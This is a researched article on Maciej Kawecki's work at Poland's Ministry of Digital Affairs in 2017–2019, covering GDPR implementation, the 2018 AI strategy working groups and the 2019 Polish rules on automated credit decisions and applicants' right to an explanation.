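# Maciej Kawecki and the Polish government's first AI policy, 2018–2019

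## Kawecki's post at the ministry and the start of Polish AI policy

Maciej Kawecki is a Polish lawyer and populariser of technology who worked at Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji) until July 2019. He became known there for coordinating Poland's adjustment to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, known in Poland as RODO), the European Union's personal data law, which has applied since 25 May 2018. In the same years, the ministry began work on a national policy for artificial intelligence. It brought outside experts together in working groups in 2018 and published a draft in 2019. The government adopted a final version in December 2020.

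Kawecki directed the ministry's Data Management Department for at least sixteen months of that period. Whether he also shaped the AI policy depends on what his department was for and which other officials were responsible for AI.

### A specialist in data protection

Kawecki studied law at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków and defended a doctoral thesis there in 2016 on the EU's data protection reform. According to a later biography, SAS's *Maciej Kawecki, PhD*, he had already spent three years at a law firm and a year running a consultancy on intellectual property in IT. He then worked as an expert in 2015 and 2016 for the Inspector General for Personal Data Protection, the authority that enforced Polish data law before the GDPR. He was one of twenty contributors to a book on the reform, *Polska i europejska reforma ochrony danych osobowych*, by Banyś, Bielak-Jomaa and colleagues (2016).

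Kawecki entered the ministry as a political adviser. He advised the digital minister, Anna Streżyńska, in 2016–2017, according to *Maciej Kawecki leaves the government* (2019), on the insurance news site beinsured.pl. As an adviser in her political cabinet, he signed a set of slides, *Unijna oraz krajowa reforma prawa ochrony danych osobowych*, which instructed the other ministries to review their own legislation against the GDPR and send in proposed changes. Any ministry that wanted an exemption had to report it by 28 February. The slides give no year but are probably from early 2017, because Kawecki expected to finish the bill "this spring" and the ministry published its first draft on 28 March 2017, according to a presentation on the Mazovia region's website, mazovia.pl (2017).

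The Data Management Department was new when Kawecki joined it. It entered the ministry's statute on 4 February 2017, according to a footnote in *Obwieszczenie Prezesa Rady Ministrów z dnia 18 lipca 2017 r* (2017), published in the official gazette, Monitor Polski. According to SAS, Kawecki joined in May 2017 as deputy director and later became director, but SAS does not give the date of his promotion.

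The ministry's impact assessment for its data protection bill, the official estimate of the bill's effects, lists Kawecki as deputy director and as the person to contact about the bill (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, *Projekt ustawy o ochronie danych osobowych*, 2017). It was completed on 18 August 2017. He has the same title in the assessment for the companion bill on sector laws (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, *Przepisy wprowadzające ustawę o ochronie danych osobowych*, 2017) and on the 2017 speakers' page of the CYBERSEC conference. He was director by 23 March 2018, if the guest list in the annual report of the Council for Digital Affairs, a body of outside advisers to the minister, is accurate (Rada do Spraw Cyfryzacji, *Sprawozdanie z działalności Rady do Spraw Cyfryzacji za rok 2018*).

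Although the Council compiled its report after the events, it seems to have used the titles officials held at the time, rather than giving Kawecki his later title throughout. It lists one man as acting director of cybersecurity in March and another as director in October, and for an official who came to two meetings it gives both the old and the new name of her office. If so, Kawecki was promoted between 18 August 2017 and 23 March 2018. The Polish Patent Office (UPRP), in *Maciej Kawecki*, lists him as director "from 2017", which would narrow the window to the last months of that year. But it leaves out his post as deputy, so 2017 may only be the year he joined the department.

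### The GDPR and the work of the Data Management Department

The GDPR governs what companies and public bodies may do with information about identifiable people. An organisation needs a legal ground to use such data, for example consent or a duty under another law. It may collect only what its purpose requires, and it must be able to prove that it complies. It must normally report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours. Before it uses data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk, it must assess that risk. Fines run up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover. In a second set of slides from his time as adviser, *Wdrożenie do porządków prawnych państw członkowskich ogólnego rozporządzenia o ochronie danych*, Kawecki put the fines first among the regulation's most far-reaching changes.

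In *Ochrona danych osobowych*, lecture slides from before the GDPR applied, Kawecki explained that the EU's legislators wanted the law to last for decades, so they wrote almost no technical requirements into it. An organisation must instead choose safeguards that fit the state of the art, the cost and the risk, and the regulator judges whether they suffice. Kawecki listed cloud computing, mobile apps and profiling among the technologies that the law had to keep up with. Profiling means using software to evaluate a person from data, for instance to predict whether a borrower will repay, and much of it now relies on machine learning. Polish officials were thus already writing rules for one use of AI, which they called profiling. Kawecki's early slides for the ministries include Article 22 of the GDPR, on decisions that software makes about people, and suggest provisions that would permit profiling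 with suitable safeguards.

An EU regulation applies directly, without a national law, but Kawecki counted about sixty provisions in the GDPR that left something for member states to decide. In Poland that job fell to the digital minister, because the law on the branches of government puts the minister responsible for informatisation in charge of shaping state policy on data protection.

In August 2017 the ministry estimated that the bill would affect about 3.4 million businesses and 68,000 public bodies. The bill set up a new supervisory authority to replace the Inspector General. In cases that went to court in 2015, complainants had waited an average of 295 days for the Inspector General's first decision and 437 for a second, and the ministry proposed to abolish the second stage. The bill also lowered the age at which a child can consent alone to an online service's use of their data from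 16 to 13, and capped fines on public bodies at 100,000 złoty. The companion bill covered banking, insurance, employment and other fields, and became a separate act in 2019. By the ministry's count in April 2018, the reform would eventually change more than 130 sector laws.

The department's documents are consistent with this account. Streżyńska's June 2017 letter to the human rights commissioner about the reform, *Odpowiedź na wystąpienie Rzecznika Praw Obywatelskich* (2017), bore the department's file mark. The ministry's August 2017 advertisement for a post in the department, *Ogłoszenie o naborze nr 14067* (2017), is mostly about information security: audits, risk estimates and staff awareness. The March 2018 advertisement, *Ogłoszenie o naborze nr 24363* (2018), is for a data protection officer who would also draft legislation and help to spread knowledge of data protection. In April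 2018 the ministry's rules, published in Dziennik Urzędowy Ministra Cyfryzacji as *Zarządzenie nr 11 Ministra Cyfryzacji z dnia 10 kwietnia 2018 r* (2018), assigned the Cybersecurity Department the ministry's own information security and oversight of the minister's own duties under the data protection act, while national policy on personal data stayed with Kawecki.

Much less is on record about his second field, the management of the state's own data. The ministry's web page on the department, gov.pl's *Data Management Department* (2019), lists eight tasks, with personal data policy last. The others concern the state's own databases: common standards for how public IT systems store data, management of source records, and projects in which public bodies analyse the data they hold. The ministry first published the page in May 2019, when Kawecki was director, but updated it in December 2021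 under a successor, so some of the tasks may have been added after he left.

Both fields matter for AI because machine learning needs large stores of usable data, and the GDPR limits who may use personal data and for what. In *Przegląd Strategii Rozwoju Sztucznej Inteligencji na Świecie* (2018), the Polish think tank Fundacja Digital Poland counted easy access to data among the marks of the world's leading AI centres and attributed the strength of American firms partly to the lack of restrictive rules on data processing. On that view, Kawecki's department could slow the development of AI as well as supply data for it.

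### How AI reached the agenda in 2018

Streżyńska lost her post as minister on 9 January 2018 in Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki's government reshuffle. *Krótka historia działu INFORMATYZACJA*, a study from June 2018, describes consternation among Polish IT specialists when no successor followed. Morawiecki promised one within days, but the appointment took fourteen weeks. In the meantime he oversaw the ministry himself, while Marek Zagórski, its secretary of state, took decisions in his name. President Andrzej Duda then appointed Zagórski minister at Morawiecki's request, as Emerging Europe reported in *Poland Appoints New Minister of Digital Affairs*.

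Zagórski had supervised Kawecki's department as secretary of state. The ministry's announcement of his appointment as minister on 17 April, which the state research institute NASK reprinted as *Marek Zagórski nowym ministrem cyfryzacji* (2018), lists his three most urgent projects: identity cards with an electronic layer, the troubled national register of vehicles and drivers, and putting the GDPR into effect. The last of these was Kawecki's reform, and the GDPR was five weeks away. The announcement then lists 5G mobile networks and a phone app for official documents, but does not mention AI.

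The push came partly from the EU. That same month, member states including Poland signed a declaration of cooperation on AI, and the European Commission then set out a common approach in a communication, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*.

Within Poland, Fundacja Digital Poland compared the AI strategies of nine countries, from the United States and China to Finland and the United Arab Emirates, and scored each from 1 to 5 in eight areas such as funding, education and research. Its president, Aleksander Kutela, argued that Poland needed a comprehensive strategy to keep pace with the best economies. The foundation said the better strategies included an honest assessment of the country's firms and skills, a main reason for pursuing AI, goals with dates, chosen industries, and a budget. France, for example, had promised €1.5 billion by 2022. The foundation concluded that no country could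 count as a leader without both a large research budget and private investment.

### Who had charge of AI

When the ministry took up AI, it had no department for it. The ministry's statute of May 2018, in Monitor Polski's *Zarządzenie nr 67 Prezesa Rady Ministrów z dnia 11 maja 2018 r* (2018), lists twelve units besides the minister's political cabinet, none with AI or innovation in its name.

Kawecki's department also did not handle open data, the policy of publishing state records for anyone to reuse. In December 2017 the ministry was recruiting for this work in its department for digital services and data openness (*Ogłoszenie o naborze nr 19564*, 2017), and from May 2018 a Department of Open Data and Skills Development was responsible for it. The Council for Digital Affairs credits Agata Miazga, the department's director, with leading the work. Open data matters here because it is the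 part of data policy that AI developers most obviously want.

The Council's guest list is the best evidence of who spoke for the ministry on each subject. The Council met eleven times in 2018 and invited Kawecki twice. In March he spoke on bringing the GDPR into Polish law, and on 28 September on the problems that had followed, including how websites should inform their users. Robert Kroplewski, the minister's plenipotentiary for the information society, was the guest at both meetings where AI was the announced subject. The minister authorises a plenipotentiary to handle one subject, and the ministry's page *Minister's plenipotentiaries* lists several. Kroplewski spoke on AI on 15 June and again on 20 July, when the topic was its development in Poland, together with a proposed "internet tax". Guest appearances are only part of an official's work, and Kawecki could have commented on AI papers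 without presenting one to the Council.

Kawecki's later biographies mostly agree with this. SAS describes his time at the ministry only as data protection reform and adds that a 2019 ranking of Poland's most influential lawyers placed him fifteenth as "the face of GDPR in Poland". The Polish Information Processing Society (PTI) used nearly the same phrase in *RODO we podchody* (2025), an article criticising Kawecki for campaigning to relieve small firms of information duties that he had helped to impose on them as coordinator of the reform.

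Among these sources, only the Patent Office's biography says that as director Kawecki was responsible for "the innovation sector" as well as the GDPR, and it does not explain the phrase. The likeliest meaning is the department's work on public databases, since its tasks came to include data analysis projects and cooperation with businesses on data-based management. The phrase could also refer to a personal assignment from Zagórski that the statute does not record. Or it may reflect Kawecki's later posts, which the same biography lists as dean of a faculty of entrepreneurship and innovation from 2019 and then vice-rector for innovation. The accounts closest to his years in office, from CYBERSEC in 2017 and beinsured.pl in 2019, mention only data protection. On this evidence, "the innovation sector" cannot be taken to mean a role in AI policy, and the Patent Office does not mention AI.

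## The 2018 working groups and the draft assumptions

In 2018 the ministry asked unpaid outside experts to work out what Poland should do about AI. The result was Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Założenia do strategii AI w Polsce* (9 November 2018), the draft assumptions for a national strategy. Four working groups wrote nearly all of its 240 pages, and the ministry added a two-page plan of action at the end. Its detailed credits are also good evidence of who worked on AI while Kawecki directed the Data Management Department.

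The draft assumptions were recommendations, not government policy. The minister, Marek Zagórski, called them in his foreword a solid basis for a national debate and for a strategic plan that the administration would draw up with the experts' help. The ministry printed a reminder at the top of every page that outsiders had prepared the recommendations pro bono, at its invitation and under its direction.

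Readers could easily confuse the working groups' suggestions with the ministry's own plan. One group suggested a central repository of anonymous medical data, which the ministry left out of its plan. Polish Science's *Polish researchers become leaders of the work on artificial intelligence* (2018), a short notice of 27 November, reported that the government had a plan and that the strategy provided for such a repository.

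### Who took part

The credits list about 180 outside experts with their employers. Six were from Samsung and four from IBM. Others came from universities, telecoms companies, law firms, think tanks and other ministries. The ministry also named experts from its own staff for each group.

| Group | Chairs | Experts from the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data-based economy | Roman Szewczyk | Hubert Romaniec, Elżbieta Kroszczyńska, Paweł Flakiewicz |
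| 2. Funding and development | Tomasz Huś | Robert Kroplewski, Michał Pukaluk |
| 3. Education | Małgorzata Starczewska-Krzysztoszek, Marta Ponikowska | Anna Podgórska-Buompane, Jarosław Sekuła, Bogusław Dębski |
| 4. Ethics and law | Sebastian Szymański; Roman Bieda for the legal subgroup | Maciej Groń, Agata Zaczek, Robert Kroplewski |

Group 3 left the fullest account of how it worked. The ministry set up the group on 6 July 2018 with 80 members, who answered a questionnaire, met four times as a whole group and worked in subgroups from 4 September to 12 October. A team of ten then edited the text. Group 1 surveyed all its members and followed up with discussions and emails. Group 2 first decided where Poland should stand in AI and then calculated what that would take.

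It is hard to tell how many of the experts supported any one recommendation. Szewczyk, from the research institute PIAP, is the only credited author of Group 1's report, and Huś, from PZU Lab, which belongs to the insurer PZU, is the only credited author of Group 2's main text. Group 3 warned that its members spoke for themselves, not for their employers, and did not all agree with every conclusion.

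### Group 1: data and the state as a customer

Group 1 sorted its advice into three periods: up to two years, up to six, and up to twelve, which meant 2030.

For the first two years, it proposed that companies and officials learn by doing, through pilot projects and EU-funded support for IT projects. It also asked the government to add the data economy to the National Smart Specialisations, a list that funding agencies use to judge grant applications. One of its examples was a project to prepare training data for English–Polish machine translation. Public bodies already held suitable texts, such as official translations of European Commission documents.

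For the period two to six years ahead, the group feared a version of the "middle-income trap" in which Polish firms would only carry out orders for the global economy. Its main remedy was for the state, as a customer, to commission systems that run on digital data. It also proposed that the state help companies pay for AI if they put their own data into public data stores. Public institutions would add data to the same stores, starting with those that already sold data and so had it in usable form. Researchers with public grants would add anonymised results. The proposals for this period also included the medical repository, which would hold anonymised, structured copies of patient records and could be fully or partly open.

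Other medium-term proposals were to let businesses use the supercomputers of scientific centres and to write standards for how public institutions manage data over the long term.

The plans for the last period are the vaguest. By 2030 Polish companies should hold lasting global dominance in selected specialisations. The group did not name these specialisations, which it expected to emerge on their own in the medium term. It proposed a Polish AI Platform, built on existing computing centres, for firms that develop their own products. It also asked readers not to treat its long-term advice as final.

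Several of these ideas would have raised problems under data protection law, which Kawecki's department handled. A company's data often describes its customers, so a condition that the company share it with the state raises the question of what legal grounds the GDPR provides, unless the company anonymises the data first. Group 1 recognised part of the problem. It described protecting collected data against misuse, and setting rules for a fair and transparent trade in data, as difficult and not fully documented. It did not propose a rule or name an office to write one, and it expected pilot projects to produce the practical knowledge.

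### Group 2: money, firms and a national data node

Group 2 wanted Poland among the top 20–25% of countries that build AI rather than only use it. It calculated that Polish revenue from building AI would have to grow at least 24-fold by 2025, to about 8.3 billion złoty. Poland would also need about 200,000 specialists and about 720 firms building AI, assuming that three in four fail within five years. The group estimated the required investment at 9.5 billion złoty by 2023, excluding basic research and education.

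The group gave two arguments for building AI. First, a country that collects data but relies on foreigners to analyse it becomes a supplier of raw material, which the group called the "Venezuela scenario". Second, AI would destroy some jobs and create others, but the new ones would go to the countries that build the technology. The group cited a forecast by the consultancy Gartner of 1,280 new jobs for every 1,000 lost.

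Some of the figures are doubtful. The group cited a British plan to spend 2.45% of GDP on AI to show that its own sum, about 0.5% of GDP, was modest. The British figure is very unlikely to be right, because it is close to Britain's target for all research and development and, by the group's own account, exceeds what Britain spends on its armed forces.

The group expected about 0.7 billion złoty for AI from EU programmes and the Polish enterprise agency, a small part of what it thought necessary. It wanted private investors to supply most of the rest. It also sharply criticised how Poland had funded innovation until then. In its view, applicants wrote plans to fit a points system, spent the grants and accounted for them, while the country's position in European innovation rankings barely moved.

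The group divided the field into six "ecosystems": business, start-ups, technology, science, the state and education. Each would have a strong leader to coordinate its members and deal with the other leaders. The proposed bodies included a National AI Innovation Fund, a research centre and a Government AI Development Centre.

The one closest to Kawecki's field was a National Data Integration Node. It would give developers a single technical interface to data from the state, science and business, with three levels of access:

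- a free "sandbox" of anonymised samples, open to everyone
- a "laboratory" with more data, for which companies would pay a fee that depended on how much data they had put into the sandbox, while scientists would enter through research grants
- full access, mainly to public and scientific data, because companies were unlikely to hand over everything they had

The node would also advise companies and public bodies on anonymisation. Group 2 justified the node by pointing out that responsibility for collecting data was scattered, so nobody had a reason to combine the data. The group also wanted a team in the Ministry of Digital Affairs to look for uses of AI in the administration, with a new post of chief data officer. The ministry already had a department for managing data, but the group did not mention it or explain how the new post would relate to its director.

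Group 2 also drew up a list of 62 "ideas for a good start", which were possible uses of AI in nine sectors rather than policy proposals. They included detecting electricity theft, using robots to scare birds away from crops, catching tax fraud and planning train repairs. The group rated the ideas by difficulty and economic potential but not by legal risk, although one of them, detecting shoppers' faces and emotions for "empathetic advertising", would have needed a legal ground under the GDPR.

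### Group 3: four kinds of training

Group 3 started from a poor position. Poland ranked 24th of 28 EU countries in the European Commission's Digital Economy and Society Index. Polish AI specialists learned mostly from online courses from foreign universities, and Polish start-ups and software firms did more than 80% of their AI projects abroad, usually as subcontractors.

The group divided training by what people would do with AI:

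- **Creating it.** Universities would offer more places in computer science and open interdisciplinary AI colleges. Students of mathematics, physics and engineering could retrain through internships of two or three months in the summer.
- **Putting it to work.** Managers, lawyers, officials and specialists in particular industries would learn what AI can do. Courses for the supervisory boards of state-owned companies would cover it as well.
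- **Using it.** Children would learn programming from primary school, along with the ethical and social side of AI. The group wanted pupils to understand, for example, that algorithms can entrench stereotypes and discrimination.
- **Adapting to it.** The state would forecast which occupations were in danger and help workers to retrain. The group had in mind call-centre, customer service, accounting and personnel staff in particular.

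To pay for this, the group proposed a tax break called EDUBOX. A company that spent 10,000 złoty on AI training could deduct 15,000 from its taxable income. A Polish Education Fund would pool public and private money. The group also wanted a blockchain platform on which students would pay for courses with "AI knowledge tokens".

Group 3 assigned tasks to individual ministries. The Ministry of Digital Affairs was to write a digital skills strategy, which Poland still lacked, and a map of the skills AI requires. Group 3 left data access and the ethical and legal questions to the other groups.

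### Group 4: ethics and law

Szymański, the chair of Group 4, is a philosopher at the University of Warsaw who works on justice and the ethics of robots. Bieda, a lawyer, led the legal subgroup. The group covered ethics and law in separate chapters of about seven pages each. In addition, 24 authors contributed to an appendix on AI law that runs to nearly a hundred pages, including their biographies, making law the largest subject in the draft assumptions by length.

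The group had plenty of expertise in data protection even without Kawecki. Grzegorz Sibiga, of the Polish Academy of Sciences, and Xawery Konarski, an advocate, had both published on it. Mirosław Wróblewski, who directed the constitutional law team in the human rights commissioner's office, specialised in privacy and personal data. Jędrzej Niklas, a researcher at the London School of Economics, studied how data-processing systems affect marginalised groups and equal treatment.

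The ministry's contributor to the appendix was Groń, the director of its International Policy Department. His biography there lists data protection, e-commerce and access to information among his specialities. His main duties were the EU's digital single market and the Polish forum on internet governance. The ministry therefore had a senior official in Group 4 who could speak about personal data, although Kawecki's department was responsible for national policy on it.

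### The ministry's action plan

The plan of action for 2018–2019 is the only part of the draft assumptions that sets out the ministry's own intentions. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji said it aimed to raise productivity and living standards, and grouped the tasks under four headings.

The ministry would help the science ministry design a programme to fund AI in industry and administration, above all in health, transport and farming. Companies would compete for grants, build a prototype and then sell it. NASK would host a Digital Innovation Hub to coordinate a network of specialised centres.

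Under education, the ministry planned a public website on AI, support for NGOs that taught senior managers about AI, and a fast track for students who wanted an AI qualification. The project heading listed only two tasks: support for AI in public administration, such as a virtual assistant for the national register of qualifications, and wider use of an electronic consignment note in transport.

Under structure, the ministry would set up a virtual institute to bring scattered AI research together and a virtual chair of AI law and ethics attached to the ministry. It would draw up a catalogue of ethical criteria that developers could apply from the design stage, and propose legal and organisational changes to make AI easier to test and introduce.

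Very little of the ministry's first plan concerned data. The only task the ministry explicitly described in terms of data was the consignment note, which it called a carrier of data and a tool of digital trust. The plan left out Group 1's public data stores, Group 2's data node and the chief data officer. The proposed legal changes might have covered access to data, but the ministry did not say so. The plan therefore omitted the proposals that would have given Kawecki's department its most obvious place in AI policy.

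The ministry assigned none of the tasks to a particular department, and a footnote allowed for other ministries to lead some of them. It wrote most of the plan in the conditional, describing what its work "would include", and set no budgets or deadlines for individual tasks. At the end of the plan, it announced that it was starting work with other ministries on permanent arrangements to coordinate AI policy, but it did not name the officials responsible.

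### Did Kawecki take part?

Kroplewski led the ministry's AI team, according to the credits. Groń led separate work on AI within Paperless/Cashless, a government programme. The credits do not list Kawecki as a leader, ministry expert, outside expert or author of the legal appendix. The first three groups' recommendations and the action plan mention neither him nor the Data Management Department. If his department's work is mentioned anywhere, it is most likely in Group 4's chapters or legal appendix, where the GDPR would naturally come up.

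Kawecki could still have contributed through his staff. The ministry named three experts for the data-based economy, Romaniec, Kroszczyńska and Flakiewicz, but did not give their departments, so one or more of them may have worked under him. The 2019 draft policy lists all three in its credits, along with Pukaluk and Zaczek. Ciesielski, Flakiewicz and colleagues prepared that draft under Kroplewski and Jan Filip Staniłko, a director at the enterprise and technology ministry who had been on the 2018 list of outside experts. The draft went to consultation a month after Kawecki left the digital ministry. This suggests a fairly stable AI team that did not depend on him, though it does not show which departments its members worked in during 2018.

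No known ministry notice, meeting record or press report from 2018 connects Kawecki with the groups. Polish Science named no officials. Kawecki appeared as a guest before Rada ds. Cyfryzacji, the minister's advisory council, only to discuss the GDPR. He did so in March, before the groups began, and again in late September, when Group 3's subgroups were in the middle of their work. This doesn't rule out a conversation or a written comment, and the ministry may never have put the groups' minutes online.

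How much Kawecki's absence from the credits matters depends on how carefully the ministry compiled them, and the evidence is mixed. The ministry credited 23 people besides Groń with writing the legal appendix, but only seven of them appear on the list immediately after, which claims to name all the outside experts. The list was therefore not compiled from a complete record. But it also includes three people from the ministry itself, one of whom, Agata Miazga, led its work on open data. If the compilers included her, they would probably have included Kawecki, the director of the Data Management Department, had he sat in one of the groups.

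Kawecki is therefore unlikely to have led any part of this work or been a regular member of a group. The ministry credited the leaders of the work by name and title, and would probably not have overlooked a department director. He quite possibly gave occasional advice on the GDPR, which might not have been credited.

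## Automated decisions and Kawecki's public statements

Of Kawecki's documented work, the reform of data protection law came closest to AI, since it included rules for decisions that software makes about people. The GDPR regulates the decision rather than the technology, so the same legal limits apply whether a program refuses a loan using machine learning or a short list of fixed rules.

Poland carried out the reform in two main steps. The new data protection act, *Ustawa z dnia 10 maja 2018 r. o ochronie danych osobowych* (2018), appeared in Dziennik Ustaw, the journal of laws, a day before the GDPR began to apply. Parliament passed the GDPR implementing act, which amended more than 140 sector laws, on 21 February 2019. It took effect on 4 May, according to a notice from UKNF, Poland's financial supervision office. Kawecki coordinated the reform, but SAS credits him only with "shared responsibility"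 for adapting Polish legislation to the GDPR.

### What Article 22 allows

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A decision in which an employee plays a real part falls outside the article, even if the employee relied on a computer's score.

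There are three exceptions. An organisation may leave the decision to software if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- the person has explicitly consented
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards

Under the first two exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Under the third, national legislators choose the safeguards. Software may base a decision on sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

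Poland used the third exception for banks and insurers. Kawecki's early slides had suggested such provisions, but the slides are weak evidence of his personal influence, because Article 22 requires any country that uses the exception to provide safeguards.

The GDPR had applied for more than eleven months before the Polish provisions took effect, and during that time banks probably had to rely on contract or consent. The new rule gave them a firmer legal basis. It also covered credit bureaus, which hold data on borrowers but usually have no contract with them.

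### Banks and insurers under the 2019 act

The provisions on credit are in Article 46 of the implementing act, *Ustawa z dnia 21 lutego 2019 r. o zmianie niektórych ustaw* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2019), which amended the Banking Law.

A new Article 105a(1a) allows banks, lending companies and credit bureaus to assess creditworthiness and credit risk by software alone, even using data covered by banking secrecy. The person assessed can demand an explanation of the basis for the decision, give their own view and have a human take part in a new decision.

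Second, a new Article 70a requires banks and other institutions authorised to grant credit to explain their assessment in writing to any applicant who asks. The explanation must cover the factors that affected the assessment, including personal data. This duty applies even if an employee made the decision. The first provision names lending companies but the second does not, so their customers probably have only the narrower right under the first.

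Article 138 of the act gave insurers similar permission, with some differences:

| | Banks and other lenders | Insurers |
|---|---|---|
| What software may decide alone | Creditworthiness and credit risk | Insurance risk and some other operations, probably including claims |
| Data it may use | Whatever the type of loan requires; the act lists 31 kinds as examples | Only the 21 kinds listed |
| Health data | Forbidden, like all other sensitive data | Allowed for the insured person |
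| Rights after an automated decision | Explanation, own view, new decision with human involvement | Explanation, own view, challenge, human intervention |
| Explanation if an employee decided | Yes, under Article 70a | No equivalent |

The list of data that banks may use is open-ended and includes sex, age, citizenship, marital status and number of dependants. The insurers' list is closed, but insurers may use health data. The GDPR allows health data in automated decisions only on the two grounds described above, and the new insurance clause mentions neither.

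The act also permitted automated processing outside finance. Under the law on employing disabled people, employers may use it for certain tasks, even with health data, if the person affected can contest the result and obtain human intervention.

The tax provision has fewer protections. A clearing house calculates a risk indicator at least once a day to help detect tax fraud. The amendment allows it to do so automatically and to use biometric data and data revealing racial or ethnic origin. The amendment adds no right to an explanation or a human review, although the process must still meet the conditions already in that part of the tax law.

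### A refused loan, step by step

Suppose someone who earns 6,000 złoty a month applies to a bank for a loan, but a typing error on the application form lists their income as 600. The bank's software refuses the loan within a minute, and no employee looks at the case.

The bank was allowed to let the software decide. It could use income, dependants and repayment history because the act lists all three, but also using a medical record would have broken the law.

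The applicant then asks for an explanation in writing. The bank must supply one free of charge, because the act lets banks charge only businesses for explanations. A useful reply would give the figure of 600 złoty as well as naming income as a factor, because the figure would reveal the mistake.

Next, the applicant sends proof of their salary, argues that they can afford the loan, and asks for a human review. A bank employee must then take part in a new decision. The act does not require the bank to reverse the refusal, so the employee may refuse again for another reason, such as a late payment on an earlier loan.

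If an employee had refused the loan in the first place, the applicant could still have asked for the written explanation but could not have demanded a new decision under Article 105a. It may be hard to tell which kind of decision the bank made, since an employee may simply confirm the computer's result.

### Who proposed the right to an explanation

The Panoptykon Foundation (2019), a Polish digital rights group, said that the right in Article 70a came from its initiative and was the first of its kind in Europe. Its lawyer Wojciech Klicki and Katarzyna Szymielewicz made both claims in an article on its website on 12 June 2019.

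They gave two main arguments for covering every credit decision. First, analysts may lack the time or skill to question a computer's result, which blurs the line between the software's assessment and the analyst's decision. Second, Polish businesses had already had a right to an explanation for several years, so there was no good reason to deny it to consumers.

The claim is plausible, but it comes from Panoptykon itself. A week later, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, published *Poland* (2019), which repeats the claim. Panoptykon wrote that article too, so it is not independent confirmation. Neither article mentions Kawecki or explains whether Panoptykon persuaded the ministry or members of parliament. If it persuaded the ministry, Kawecki's department would probably have handled the proposal.

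The proposal could have entered the act at several stages. One draft, *Ustawa o zmianie niektórych ustaw w związku z zapewnieniem stosowania rozporządzenia 2016/679* (2018), dates from 8 May 2018, nine months before parliament passed the final text.

The ministry prepared and coordinated the bill as a whole, but Kawecki was not responsible for every provision in it. The information duties that PTI blames on him, for example, come from Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR.

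Panoptykon did not think the new right solved everything, because banks could still keep the logic of their models secret as proprietary information. Klicki and Szymielewicz hoped that individual explanations would at least show what data went in and what assessment came out, and start a discussion about discrimination. They worried about single mothers, foreigners and people without regular employment contracts. The act's list of permitted data includes marital status, citizenship and form of employment.

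### How banks responded

Banks were slow to give the kind of explanation that Panoptykon wanted. In July 2020 the financial supervisor reported that they often gave general categories of data without details about the applicant, which it considered contrary to what legislators intended. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, covered this criticism in its article *In Poland, a law made loan algorithms transparent. Implementation is nonexistent*.

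AlgorithmWatch's reporter also tested the law. In September 2020 the reporter bought a games console on credit, got approval in less than a minute and asked Santander Consumer Bank to explain the decision. The bank took three months to reply, and the act sets no deadline. The page-and-a-half reply listed eight general factors, such as household data and source of income. The reporter still could not tell whether a slightly lower salary or having a child would have changed the result.

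The supervisor found the same problem across the banking sector. A case published by Poland's Supreme Administrative Court (NSA) began with a similar complaint. In 2021, a bank refused someone a credit card and attributed the decision to several factors, such as age and employment. The applicant considered this explanation a template answer.

Few customers seem to have used the right. AlgorithmWatch asked the ten largest banks for figures, and only two gave them. PKO Bank Polski had received 859 requests, and Credit Agricole 1,025 since May 2019. Polish banks granted almost 6.8 million instalment loans to consumers between April 2019 and November 2020. These figures do not give a reliable rate of use, because only two banks reported requests and the loan total excludes refusals.

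In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the GDPR's protection by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. DELab UW, a research centre at the University of Warsaw, noted that Article 70a refers only to institutions that grant loans, and argued that applicants should keep their protection when another company does the scoring.

An Austrian telephone operator refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the court ruled that the person was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made, as Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision* reported. The Polish right remains broader in one respect, because it also covers decisions that employees make.

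### What Kawecki said in office

No documented statement by Kawecki on the credit provisions is available to compare with Panoptykon's. Panoptykon, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch do not quote him. The biographical accounts from SAS and PTI include no statements he made as an official about AI, algorithms, profiling, public data or what the state should aim for.

Kawecki very probably spoke in public about at least some of these subjects. According to SAS, the Forum of Electronic Media named him "Personality of the Year 2018" for helping put the GDPR into effect, and an official with that profile would have given interviews and conference talks. Records of the parliamentary committees that examined the bill are also likely to contain his comments, especially on banks. Until such statements are found, his position on Article 70a is unknown, including whether he welcomed Panoptykon's proposal, resisted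 it or left it to others.

The closest evidence of what Kawecki thought Poland should do with AI is indirect. The annual report of the minister's advisory council lists the subjects of his two talks in 2018 but does not record what he said. His slides on profiling are older, and they explain what the law required more than his own views. The goals in the 2018 draft assumptions do not show his views either, because they came from other people.

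### *AlgoPolska* and the case for a different debate

In July 2019, the month Kawecki left the ministry, the Polish organisations Centrum Cyfrowe and Klub Jagielloński published the report *AlgoPolska* (Mileszyk, Paszcza and Tarkowski, 2019). *AlgoPolska* treated automated decisions as central to technology policy and argued that Poland should talk less about AI and more about automated decision-making.

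Their first reason was that "artificial intelligence" is a vague term that makes people think of film robots and distracts them from ordinary software that already affects their lives. They gave the example of Sophia, a humanoid robot that appeared as a special guest at a conference in Poland, although experts doubted how intelligent it was. Debate about AI also tends to leave out simple programs with fixed rules, which can have serious effects on people too.

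Their second reason concerned economic strategy. In their view, Polish policy concentrated on research and on products for export, while Polish institutions made little use of AI. They thought Poland had little chance of leading the world in AI development, but could lead in setting standards for automated decisions and learn from the mistakes of countries that had introduced them earlier. A late start had already made it easier for Polish banks to adopt modern electronic banking.

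This is quite far from the 2018 working group's aim of making Poland one of the leading builders of AI. It is closer to the data protection reform, which also dealt with decisions and their effects on people. Article 70a fits *AlgoPolska* particularly well because Mileszyk and colleagues were interested in systems where people and software share a decision, while Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions.

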